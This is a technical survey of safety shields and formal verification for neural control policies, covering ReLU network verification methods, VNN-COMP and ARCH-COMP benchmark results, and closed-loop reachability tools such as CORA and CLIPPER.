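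Kim and colleagues call a filter a *proper shield* if, for every observation and history, it returns an action that obeys the rules. Before deployment, their check uses the dynamics, the rules and the range of possible inputs to determine whether the rules are realizable. If they aren't, the designer has to relax them or change the system.

The rules use an extension of *linear temporal logic* that combines terms such as "always" and "at the next step" with arithmetic on real numbers. Realizability is undecidable when rules can refer freely to earlier values, because each value can then depend on the one before it in an unlimited chain.

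A robot that moves along a line illustrates how Kim and colleagues get around this. It has position x, moves by a at each step, and must not return to the same interval within a set number of steps. The usual way to describe its motion is "x equals the previous x plus the previous a". Kim and colleagues replace this with "if x + a lies in interval r, then the next x lies in r", so the check only has to track which of finitely many intervals the robot has recently visited. They call the formulas that allow this rewriting the *anticipation fragment* and prove that realizability is decidable for these formulas.

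Kim and colleagues' navigation robot takes 23 laser distance readings, and each of its actions is a turn followed by a movement forwards or backwards. One rule forbids turning right if any reading is below a precomputed threshold, and another does the same for left turns. Other rules limit the movement so that the robot stops short of obstacles in its path. A robot that isn't touching anything can always obey these rules by standing still. But the rule against repeating an action in the same place forbids standing still twice in a row, so it is no longer obvious that a permissible action always exists. For the experiments, they chose a version of this rule that had passed the offline check.

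When the robot's policy proposes a forbidden action, an optimiser looks for a permissible one with the most similar turn. If it doesn't finish in time, the filter uses any permissible action that a solver can find. Kim and colleagues tested policies of different quality, including one that received no laser data. Each entry shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision:

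| Policy | No filter | Collision rules | With the repetition rule | With the optimiser as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| No laser data | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The remaining collisions happened because the laser readings don't cover every direction, so the robot can miss an obstacle between two beams. The proof covers only obstacles that appear in the readings. In a second simulation, four agents had to cross paths while keeping their distance, and the filter could use their exact positions. The filter reduced collisions from 35–49% to zero and raised the success rate from 53–66% to 93–97%.

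Training with a constraint on collisions was less effective. Of the 50 navigation agents Kim and colleagues trained this way, even the best five collided in 5% to 9% of runs.

They don't report how long a correction takes, and they list real-time operation as an open problem for their method. Kochdumper and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. They ran their filter on a real car but don't prove in advance that it will always find a permissible action.

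### When corrections get in the way

A filter can keep an agent safe and still stop it from completing its task. For the navigation policy that had no laser data, the collision rules prevented every crash but raised the success rate only from 22% to 40%. The robot often moved back and forth in front of an obstacle until time ran out.

Projection can trap a robot in the same way. Suppose a robot controls its velocity (a₁, a₂) and stands at a long wall, with its goal directly behind the wall. The policy proposes (1, 0), which points straight at the goal. The rule is a₁ ≤ 0, so the nearest permissible action is (0, 0). The robot stands still, and the same thing happens at the next step.

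With a hard safety rule and an exact check, a safe policy always passes, so corrections are never unnecessary. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when the rule allows a small probability of failure, a filter cannot in general both enforce the rule and leave every safe policy uncorrected. Suppose a coin toss takes an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and one that certainly leads to disaster, and the rule allows a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that takes the bad action in only one of the rooms obeys the rule, whichever room it is. A filter that never corrects a safe policy must therefore allow the bad action in both rooms, because it observes only the room the agent is in, not what the policy would have done in the other. But it then also allows a policy that takes the bad action in both rooms, which is certain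 to end in disaster. Their proof covers finite sets of states and actions, but the difficulty doesn't come from finiteness.

One reply to the objection is to train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns to work within the limits. Kochdumper and colleagues tried this with a quadrotor whose reference path ran partly through a forbidden region. The agent trained with the filter needed 400,000 steps, the same number as an agent that ignored the limits, while an agent that was only penalized for violations needed 2 million. The filtered agent was the only one that never violated the limits during training, and it flew more smoothly than an agent given the filter only after training. The tracking results of PS2-RL also support this approach.

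*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports similar benefits. Agents trained with a filter that simulates the future before accepting an action had no violations in two tasks across five training runs each. In a task called Circle, they also learned substantially faster and earned a higher return than agents trained without a filter. One likely reason is that the filter leaves fewer actions to explore. However, Krasowski and colleagues point out that an unfiltered agent may learn more about the dynamics by trying unsafe actions.

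Another response is to guide the agent's route. At the wall, a planner with a map could set an intermediate goal beyond the wall's end. The policy might then propose (0.5, 0.9), which projection would change to (0, 0.9), moving the robot along the wall. The planner doesn't need to be verified, because the filter still checks every action. It also helps to plan further ahead than the agent will execute before replanning, which Kochdumper and colleagues do partly to avoid dead ends. The repetition rule of Kim and colleagues needs no map. It only stops the robot from repeating what has just failed, and it raised the success rate of the policy without laser data from 40% to 47%.

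Neither training nor guidance helps if the check rejects every action that would complete the task. Suppose a robot 0.8 m wide has to pass through a 1 m doorway, and the check allows for a position error of 0.15 m on either side. The check then requires the doorway to be at least 1.1 m wide, so it will reject every action that takes the robot through, even if the actual error is only a centimetre.

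## Can a trained policy be proved to choose permissible actions before it runs?

A filter never has to correct a policy that proposes only permissible actions. Proving in advance that a policy does this means showing that its output π(x) lies in the permissible set A(x) for every input x in a region X. Researchers call this *open-loop* verification because it treats the policy as a function from inputs to actions and leaves out the system the policy controls.

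Good test results don't prove that a policy will always choose permissible actions. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world without hitting anything. The five best reached the target in 91% to 97% of runs and had no collisions in 100 random trials. But for each of the five, a verifier found inputs that would lead the agent to make an unsafe move.

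### Searching for a counterexample

Like the solvers for real arithmetic, a verifier searches for a violation. Given a condition P describing the region X and a condition Q describing impermissible outputs, it checks whether some x satisfies both P(x) and Q(π(x)). "SAT" means that such an x, a counterexample, exists, and "UNSAT" proves that the policy is safe throughout X.

Most of these tools are built for networks with ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It is active when it passes z on and inactive when it outputs zero. If we knew which neurons were active, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a linear program could look for a counterexample. But N neurons can have up to 2ᴺ patterns of activity, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons, a small network by current standards.

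### A network with two neurons

Suppose a policy has one input x, between −1 and 1, and outputs the action

a = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The rule is a ≤ 1.5. The policy obeys it because a is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier has to prove this from the computations of the individual neurons.

Interval arithmetic computes a range for each neuron's output. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the rule. The bound is loose because it allows for both neurons outputting 1 at once, although one outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the other only at x = −1.

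*Linear bounds* limit each ReLU term by a linear function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, leaving an upper bound of exactly 1 on the sum.

Splitting the range at x = 0 also works. For x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs zero and the first outputs at most 1. For x ≤ 0, the first outputs zero and the second at most 1. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 1 on each half.

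*Bound propagation* extends the first two calculations to many layers. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive, so its output needs no approximation. The verifier substitutes these linear expressions layer by layer until it has bounded the action in terms of the input.

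A negative weight also requires a line below the neuron's output. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound is. For example, t = x − ReLU(2x − 1) rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. With α = 0 or α = 1, the upper bound on t is 1. With α = ½, it is ½, the true maximum. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to tighten its bounds.

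If the bounds can't prove the rule, a *branch and bound* verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately, repeating this until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. It can cut the range of an input, as above, or split on a neuron by treating the active and inactive cases separately. As with splitting reachable sets, cutting input ranges is practical only when there are few inputs. Kim and colleagues' navigation robot has 23 laser readings, and halving the range of each would give more than eight million pieces.

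*Mixed-integer programming* writes the same cases as inequalities. Each undecided neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 1 forces y = z, and setting δ = 0 forces y = 0. A solver can then maximise the action over all inputs, which gives 1 for the two-neuron policy. Solvers usually start by letting δ take fractional values, and this relaxation has the same upper line as bound propagation. The relaxation is tighter when l and u are closer together, so α,β-CROWN computes good bounds before it uses this method. It reserves the method for smaller networks.

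### Why the search is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the counterexample search for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A benchmark in the annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

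One way to build the network uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so that y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which are not valid answers to the puzzle. The tent function is zero only at 0 and 1, so these values are excluded by requiring y₂ ≤ 0, where y₂ is the sum of the tents for all the variables. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is then a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that can always decide whether such an input exists can solve 3-SAT.

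Linear bounds alone don't rule out x = ½, because the linear upper bound on ReLU(2x − 1) is x, which makes the lower bound on the tent zero everywhere. Splitting at ½ makes the tent exact on each side, which leaves only x = 0 on the left and x = 1 on the right. Branch and bound therefore ends up trying true and false for each variable. In the worst case, this means 2ᵛ combinations for v variables, unless the bounds rule out many of them together.

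Verification tools often succeed in practice. Four tools solved all 100 formulas in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, but a particular network may still be quick to verify.

### When the limit depends on the state

The rule a ≤ 1.5 is the same for every input. When the permissible set varies with the state, the verifier has to compare each action with the limit for the input that produced it.

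Suppose the car approaches the wall at 9 m/s, and for distances d from 9.1 to 9.6 m its policy is π(d) = 4(d − 9.1). The policy outputs 0 m/s² at 9.1 m and 2 m/s² at 9.6 m, both of which are permissible. If the verifier bounds the action and the distance separately, it has to consider an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 9.1 m, which would be unsafe but which the policy never outputs at that distance.

The remedy is to carry the distance through to the output and bound the difference between the two sides of the rule. The car's stopping condition is 9.0 + 0.185a + 0.001a² ≤ d, and its squared term is a problem for tools that accept only linear conditions. Between −5 and 3, however, a² is at most 15 − 2a, so it is enough to prove that

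d − 9.015 − 0.183a ≥ 0

For this policy, the left side has a minimum of 0.085, at 9.1 m, so the policy is safe over the whole range. In exchange, the limit is slightly conservative. At 9.3 m, it is 1.557 m/s² instead of 1.608 m/s².

The VNN-COMP benchmark LinearizeNN requires the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft to stay close to a linear function of its input. The original VNN-LIB query language could not express this requirement, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that copies the input to the output layer. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the new version of the language, which allows arithmetic on inputs and outputs and can refer to several networks in one query.

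Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, verify policies against polynomial limits without giving up completeness. Their algorithm, Mosaic, works as follows:

1. Enclose each nonlinear condition between piecewise linear ones.
2. Divide the input space so that each piece has only linear conditions, and give each piece to an ordinary verifier.
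3. If the verifier reports a counterexample, find the surrounding region where the same neurons are active. The network is linear there, so an exact solver can test the original polynomial condition using only the inputs as variables.

Mosaic's last step removes false alarms that the approximation caused. The division also avoids repeated work. In a study of aircraft collision avoidance, simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

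Their permissible sets come from a proof in differential dynamic logic, which shows that any controller that stays within certain limits keeps the system in a control-invariant set. The verifier then has to show only that the network obeys those limits for every state in the set. By the same induction as for run-time checks, the system stays safe for an unlimited time, and nobody has to simulate the network and the dynamics together. (Closed-loop tools do analyse the two together, and Sasaki, in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, describes a separate competition for them.)

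Teuber and colleagues applied the method to a set of eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. Each network corresponds to one previous advisory and has 270 ReLU neurons. They considered encounters with an aircraft in level flight. Excluding advisories that the airspace is clear, they proved two of the networks safe, each in about 20 minutes. For the other six, they mapped all the unsafe regions, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network, in about four to five and a half hours. In one case, the advisory changed from climb to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

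The analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds for an adaptive cruise control. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) extended the approach to a car on a motorway.

### What the tools can solve

VNN-COMP tests every tool on the same networks, under the same rules, and on hardware of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none if it runs out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Each benchmark counts equally towards the final score, however many questions it contains.

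In 2025 α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 questions, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 questions. These were the top six:

| Tool | Questions solved | Share | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
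| vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 1 |

The runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. A simple baseline, which searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%. Much of the improvement over this baseline comes from running branch and bound on graphics processors, as the best tools do.

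Four of the benchmarks concern control:

| Benchmark | What the network does | Inputs | Parameters | Questions | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advises aircraft how to turn | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 3 |
| cersyve | certifies that a controlled system stays safe | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 9 |
| LSNC-ReLU | stabilises a quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | 2 |

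ACAS Xu is the best-known benchmark in the field. Each of its 45 networks scores five possible advisories, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score, so the action space is discrete even though the inputs are continuous. Early attempts to solve verification queries on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every query within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

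The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many as the classifier and 13 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about the image classifier, but only 62% of those about two image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. PyRAT proved none of the 68 true statements about the quadrotor controller, which has 275 parameters.

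The size of the region X also affects how large a network can be verified. Image verification usually covers small changes to one picture, whereas a policy has to be safe in every state it may encounter. Teuber and colleagues note that verifiers for small input changes can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLU neurons. For statements about the whole input space, they considered the 270 neurons they handled to be at the frontier in 2024.

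### How far to trust an "UNSAT"

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is hard to check. The competition's organizers usually don't know the right answers, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT answered "safe" to all 200 questions about the image transformers, while α,β-CROWN could prove safety for only 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed most questions with counterexamples, so the result is weak evidence that its proofs are sound. On another benchmark, where counterexamples were available, ACT gave seven wrong answers.

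Some tools don't offer proofs. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs, and answers "UNSAT", meaning that no violation exists, if the extremes it finds obey the rule. In the 2025 competition, this produced 55 wrong answers, or 437 when the organisers allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in checking counterexamples.

Rounding makes borderline cases ambiguous even for rigorous tools. In a 2026 benchmark of 50 statements about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while two other tools found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so at least one statement was both proved and refuted. No tool lost points, probably because a new rule accepts a counterexample within a small tolerance but doesn't let it overturn another tool's proof. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses the underlying problem that existing methods can't certify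 the software that runs the network.

The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. That would remove the need to trust a large, complicated verifier.

### Proving part of the input space

A verifier returns "SAT" if even one input makes the policy choose an unsafe action, so a policy that is safe almost everywhere can still fail. Corsi and colleagues analysed hundreds of trained agents and found none that was safe for every input. Running a filter at every step prevents unsafe actions, but in their tests it made the agents 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions.

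Their method, *verification-guided shielding*, uses the filter only where the policy might need it:

1. Divide the input space into regions, and use random samples to estimate which are safe.
2. Run the verifier Marabou on each region that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, mark the region as unsafe.
3. Group the unsafe regions into a smaller number of clusters.
4. Describe the clusters with a compact formula.
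5. During operation, activate the filter whenever the input satisfies the formula.

The guarantee covers the whole input space, because each input either lies in a region where the policy is proved safe or activates the filter. Sampling errors can't make the result unsound, since Marabou checks every region before the policy runs there without a filter. Sampling is used for speed, because finding the exact safe portion of the input space is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

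The clusters are necessary because the first two steps leave about 60,000 unsafe regions in the two-dimensional world, and searching them all at every time step could take as much time as the method saves. The clusters may include some safe inputs, which only makes the filter run more often than necessary.

Corsi and colleagues report that the method significantly reduces running time in this world and in a robot navigation task. The saving depends on how often the agent enters the unsafe regions. If a filtered step takes 35 times as long as an unfiltered one and the filter is active in 10% of steps, the average step takes 4.4 times as long as an unfiltered one, plus the time to evaluate the formula. If the filter is active in half the steps, it takes 18 times as long, plus the same evaluation time.

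## Can the policy and the system it steers be verified together?

The proofs in the previous section treat each state separately. They guarantee that the system stays safe over time only if the permissible actions keep it inside a control-invariant set, as the car's stopping rule does. For many systems nobody has found such a set, so designers use simpler limits, such as "no collision during the next control step". A policy can obey such a limit at almost every step and still crash.

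He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained navigation policies with seven methods. For each state the robot visited, they bounded the actions the policy could choose if its observations were off by up to 0.01. A state passed if nine actions spread across those bounds would each keep the robot clear of obstacles for one control interval. In runs that ended in a collision, 85% to 94% of the states passed. The researchers point out that this check does not prove closed-loop safety.

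*Closed-loop verification* follows the policy and the dynamics together. Given a set X₀ of starting states, an unsafe set U and a horizon of T steps, it has to prove that

xₖ ∉ U for every x₀ in X₀ and every k from 0 to T, where xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ))

Here f is the dynamics. If there are disturbances, the statement must hold for all of them. Many tasks also require every trajectory to reach a goal. This kind of proof doesn't need a control-invariant set, but it covers only the T steps.

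### Why separate bounds grow

Suppose a policy steers a car back to the centre of its lane. When the car is x metres off centre, the policy sets a sideways velocity of a = −x m/s and holds it for half a second. The next offset is x + 0.5a = 0.5x, so a car that starts within 1 m of the centre halves its offset at every step.

A tool that bounds the network and the dynamics separately ignores how the action a depends on the offset x. It computes only that both lie between −1 and 1, so it allows x + 0.5a to be as large as 1.5. It therefore includes cases such as a car at the left edge steering further left, which the policy never does. After ten steps, the computed bound on the offset is 58 m, while the true offset is at most 1 mm.

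Keeping the action as a function of the state solves this problem. Even if the tool can show only that a lies within 0.1 of −x, the next offset must lie within 0.05 of 0.5x. The bound on the offset then falls to 0.55 m after one step and approaches 0.1 m with further steps.

### Two families of tools

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides the existing tools into two families. *Propagative* tools push a set of states through the network and then through the dynamics, one control step at a time. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both, so the factors that describe the state also describe the action, which preserves the connection between state and action. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and *Taylor models* (polynomials plus an interval that contains their error) for the dynamics. This lets it handle larger networks, but it has to combine two kinds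 of description.

*Combinatorial* tools extend the mixed-integer encoding of a network to the whole closed loop. They approximate the dynamics with a piecewise linear function and add 0-or-1 variables that select which piece applies. This also preserves the connections, but the search can be slow. On a task with a 500-neuron network, two combinatorial tools, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, took 66 minutes and four and a half hours respectively. Combinatorial tools also can't encode networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid.

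### ARCH-COMP 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP competition tests closed-loop tools on shared tasks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four propagative tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several versions. All the tools ran on the same hardware. In the table, a plain number is the proof time in seconds. A cross marks a violation, a question mark means no answer, an asterisk marks a proof that covers only a smaller set of starting states, and a dash means no reported result.

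| Task | State variables | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in bounds | 4 | 20 s (20) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 | – |
| Cart on a spring, reach goal (sigmoid) | 4 | 5 s (10) | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Cart on a spring, reach goal (tanh) | 4 | 5 s (10) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
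| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Aircraft avoidance | 3, plus last advisory | 10 s (10) | 3 proved, 5 ✗ | 3 proved, 5 ✗ | 2 proved, 2 ✗ | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | ✗ 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, wide limits | 4 | 1 s (20) | ? 5.6 | 67.3 | 824.7 | – |
| Double pendulum, narrow limits | 4 | 0.4 s (20) | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 0.4 | – |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | ✗ 1.9 | – |
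| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | * 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | ? 95.0 | – | * 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 6 s (30) | 411.6 | 134.9 | ? | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 s (500) | * 227.2 | ? 6.5 | – | – |

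Each aircraft case took less than 0.4 s. The entry for immrax on attitude control is unclear because the results table marks the rule as violated, while the text describes it as verified.

The quadrotor starts with an uncertain position and velocity and has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06. CORA proved that it does in about half a minute. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain variables to 1% of its original width, which left a trillionth of the starting set's volume. The proof covers only altitude, so it doesn't show that the quadrotor avoids anything.

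In the docking task, a spacecraft has to stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set CORA computed grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also very small, since at the worst corner of the starting set the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach found a proof with the range of starting velocities halved.

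The cart-pole controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 s, so a tool must pass its sets through the network 500 times. Each pass can add error, and at the end the position and angle have to be within 0.001 of zero. CORA found a proof only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its original width in each of the four dimensions, which left 2.6% of the original volume.

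None of the networks has more than about a thousand neurons. The tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Continuous and discrete time

In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach model a system that moves continuously while the network holds each action until its next measurement. immrax instead models a network that updates its action continuously. This explains the disagreement over the pendulum, where the other three tools proved that the rule held and immrax found a violation.

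Other methods replace the continuous motion with *Euler steps*, which use the rate of change at the start of each interval for the whole interval:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ, π(xₖ))Δt

In this formula, f gives the rate of change instead of the next state. A proof about Euler steps doesn't automatically apply to the real system. For the car 9.3 m from the wall at 9 m/s, an Euler step of 0.1 s leaves out the extra distance the car covers as it speeds up. The stopping rule then allows accelerations up to 1.65 m/s², although the true limit is 1.608 m/s².

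The difference also affects benchmark results. CORA had verified the pendulum rule and both goal-reaching rules for the cart on a spring in continuous time, but when Akinwande and colleagues converted the benchmarks to Euler steps, they found by sampling that all three rules fail.

### How CLIPPER works

CLIPPER, the tool that Akinwande and colleagues propose, applies the methods of single-network verifiers to the whole closed loop:

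1. Chain copies of the network and the dynamics into one graph, in which the state after each step is the input to the next.
2. Use a grid of points to enclose every nonlinear term in the dynamics between two surfaces made of flat pieces.
3. Replace each pair of surfaces with one linear function below the term and one above it.
4. Propagate linear bounds through the graph.
5. If the bounds are inconclusive, apply branch and bound.

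Suppose the dynamics contain v², with v between 8 and 10, and the grid points are 8, 9 and 10. The upper surface joins the values 64, 81 and 100 with straight lines. These lines rise above v² by at most 0.25, so lowering them by 0.25 gives a valid lower surface. Comparing values at the three grid points is enough to find linear bounds with a slope of 18. The lower bound is 18v − 81.25 and the upper bound is 18v − 80, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER splits the range at 9 and chooses a new slope for each half, the gap falls to 0.25.

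CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable in half at any time step, which tightens every bound that depends on that variable, or it can split on whether a neuron is active. It uses gradients to estimate which split will help most. On the benchmarks it never chose a neuron, because most of the error came from the dynamics. In the 500-neuron unicycle network, only seven neurons could switch between active and inactive during the first pass. With 96 pieces, allowing splits in the middle of a trajectory made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

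To save time, CLIPPER normally encloses the states in a box after each step. This discards the relationships between variables and between different times. If the check fails at some step, CLIPPER computes linear bounds from that step back to the start, which keeps those relationships.

### What CLIPPER proved

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 discrete-time tasks. Eight of the rules appear to hold, and the table shows the six that at least one tool proved, with times in seconds:

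| Task | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 10.0 | no proof | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring, stay in bounds | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | no proof | no proof | 13.3 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 20.0 | 2.4 | no proof |
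| Navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof | no proof | 7.4 |

The reported totals are ten solved tasks for CLIPPER and eight for CORA, but these include false rules for which a tool only had to compute a reachable set. CLIPPER produced six proofs and CORA five. CLIPPER is much faster than the two combinatorial tools, but CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and navigation tasks, probably because boxes fit badly around sets that rotate as the vehicle turns. No tool proved the quadrotor or docking rules in discrete time.

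CLIPPER was also tested on an emergency-braking system from earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak, in which the controller sees an image that a second network generates from the distance to an obstacle. The earlier analysis had left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of distance and speed undecided. The new analysis settled 1,116 of them, but 1,105 of these followed from a simple argument that drag would stop the car in time even if the controller never braked. Only the other 11 depended on CLIPPER's analysis of the network.

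### Training policies that are easier to verify

In the navigation benchmark, a robot has to drive around a square obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. The two controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained only one to be robust. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times faster than the standard one, for which it had to split the starting set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. These results compare just two networks, but the robust one was easier to verify with every tool tried on both.

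Wendl, Koller and colleagues, in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Surround the observed state with a small box of possible observations.
2. Propagate the box through the policy to get a zonotope that contains every action the policy could choose.
3. Carry out the action at the zonotope's centre, plus some random noise for exploration.
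4. Adjust the policy to increase the expected reward of the central action and make the zonotope narrower.

A narrower zonotope means the policy reacts less to small changes in its input. Sets of states then spread less as they pass through the network, so the verifier needs fewer splits. The algorithm can also use sets to train its *critic*, the network that estimates future reward, but ordinary training is faster.

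He and colleagues instead trained their policy to limit the cost of its worst runs. In their check, 99.1% of states passed, compared with 98.4% for the same learning algorithm without safety constraints. They kept the hidden layers to 26 neurons because their verifier required small networks.

### Policies shaped like trees

A *decision tree* chooses an action by comparing one state variable at a time with a threshold. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with a fixed action. A verification tool can cut a box of states along the thresholds so that each piece has a single known action. This step is exact, so only the dynamics need approximating.

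*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) also uses failed proofs to improve the tree. When a set of states breaks the rule, the method traces it back to earlier states, starts half of the new training runs there, and then verifies the retrained tree. In a task where a car must build momentum to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 attempts produced a policy that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps. Retraining without the counterexamples succeeded in 46, so much of the benefit came from training and checking repeatedly.

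Their discrete-time version of the cart-pole was harder. On average, the initial trees were provably safe for 63.8 steps and the retrained ones for at least 92.7, but no tree was provably safe for all 200. The over-approximation widened the typical box by at most 0.02% per step. However, a box that slightly crosses a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action, and the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. Retraining also lowered the average return from 496 to 423 out of 500.

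Another cart-pole tree scored nearly perfectly but broke the rule from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Testing it with 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss these failures.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof for 200 steps doesn't rule out a failure at step 201. In the lane example, however, a proof for one step gives a permanent guarantee. Every car that starts within 1 m of the centre is within 0.55 m of it after one step, so it is still inside the starting set and the same argument applies to the next step.

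*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) generalised this into the first method for proving that a neural policy is safe for unlimited time. The method over-approximates the set of states reachable after each step, and stops when one of these sets lies entirely inside the union of the earlier ones. No later step can reach a state outside that union, so the policy is safe forever if none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

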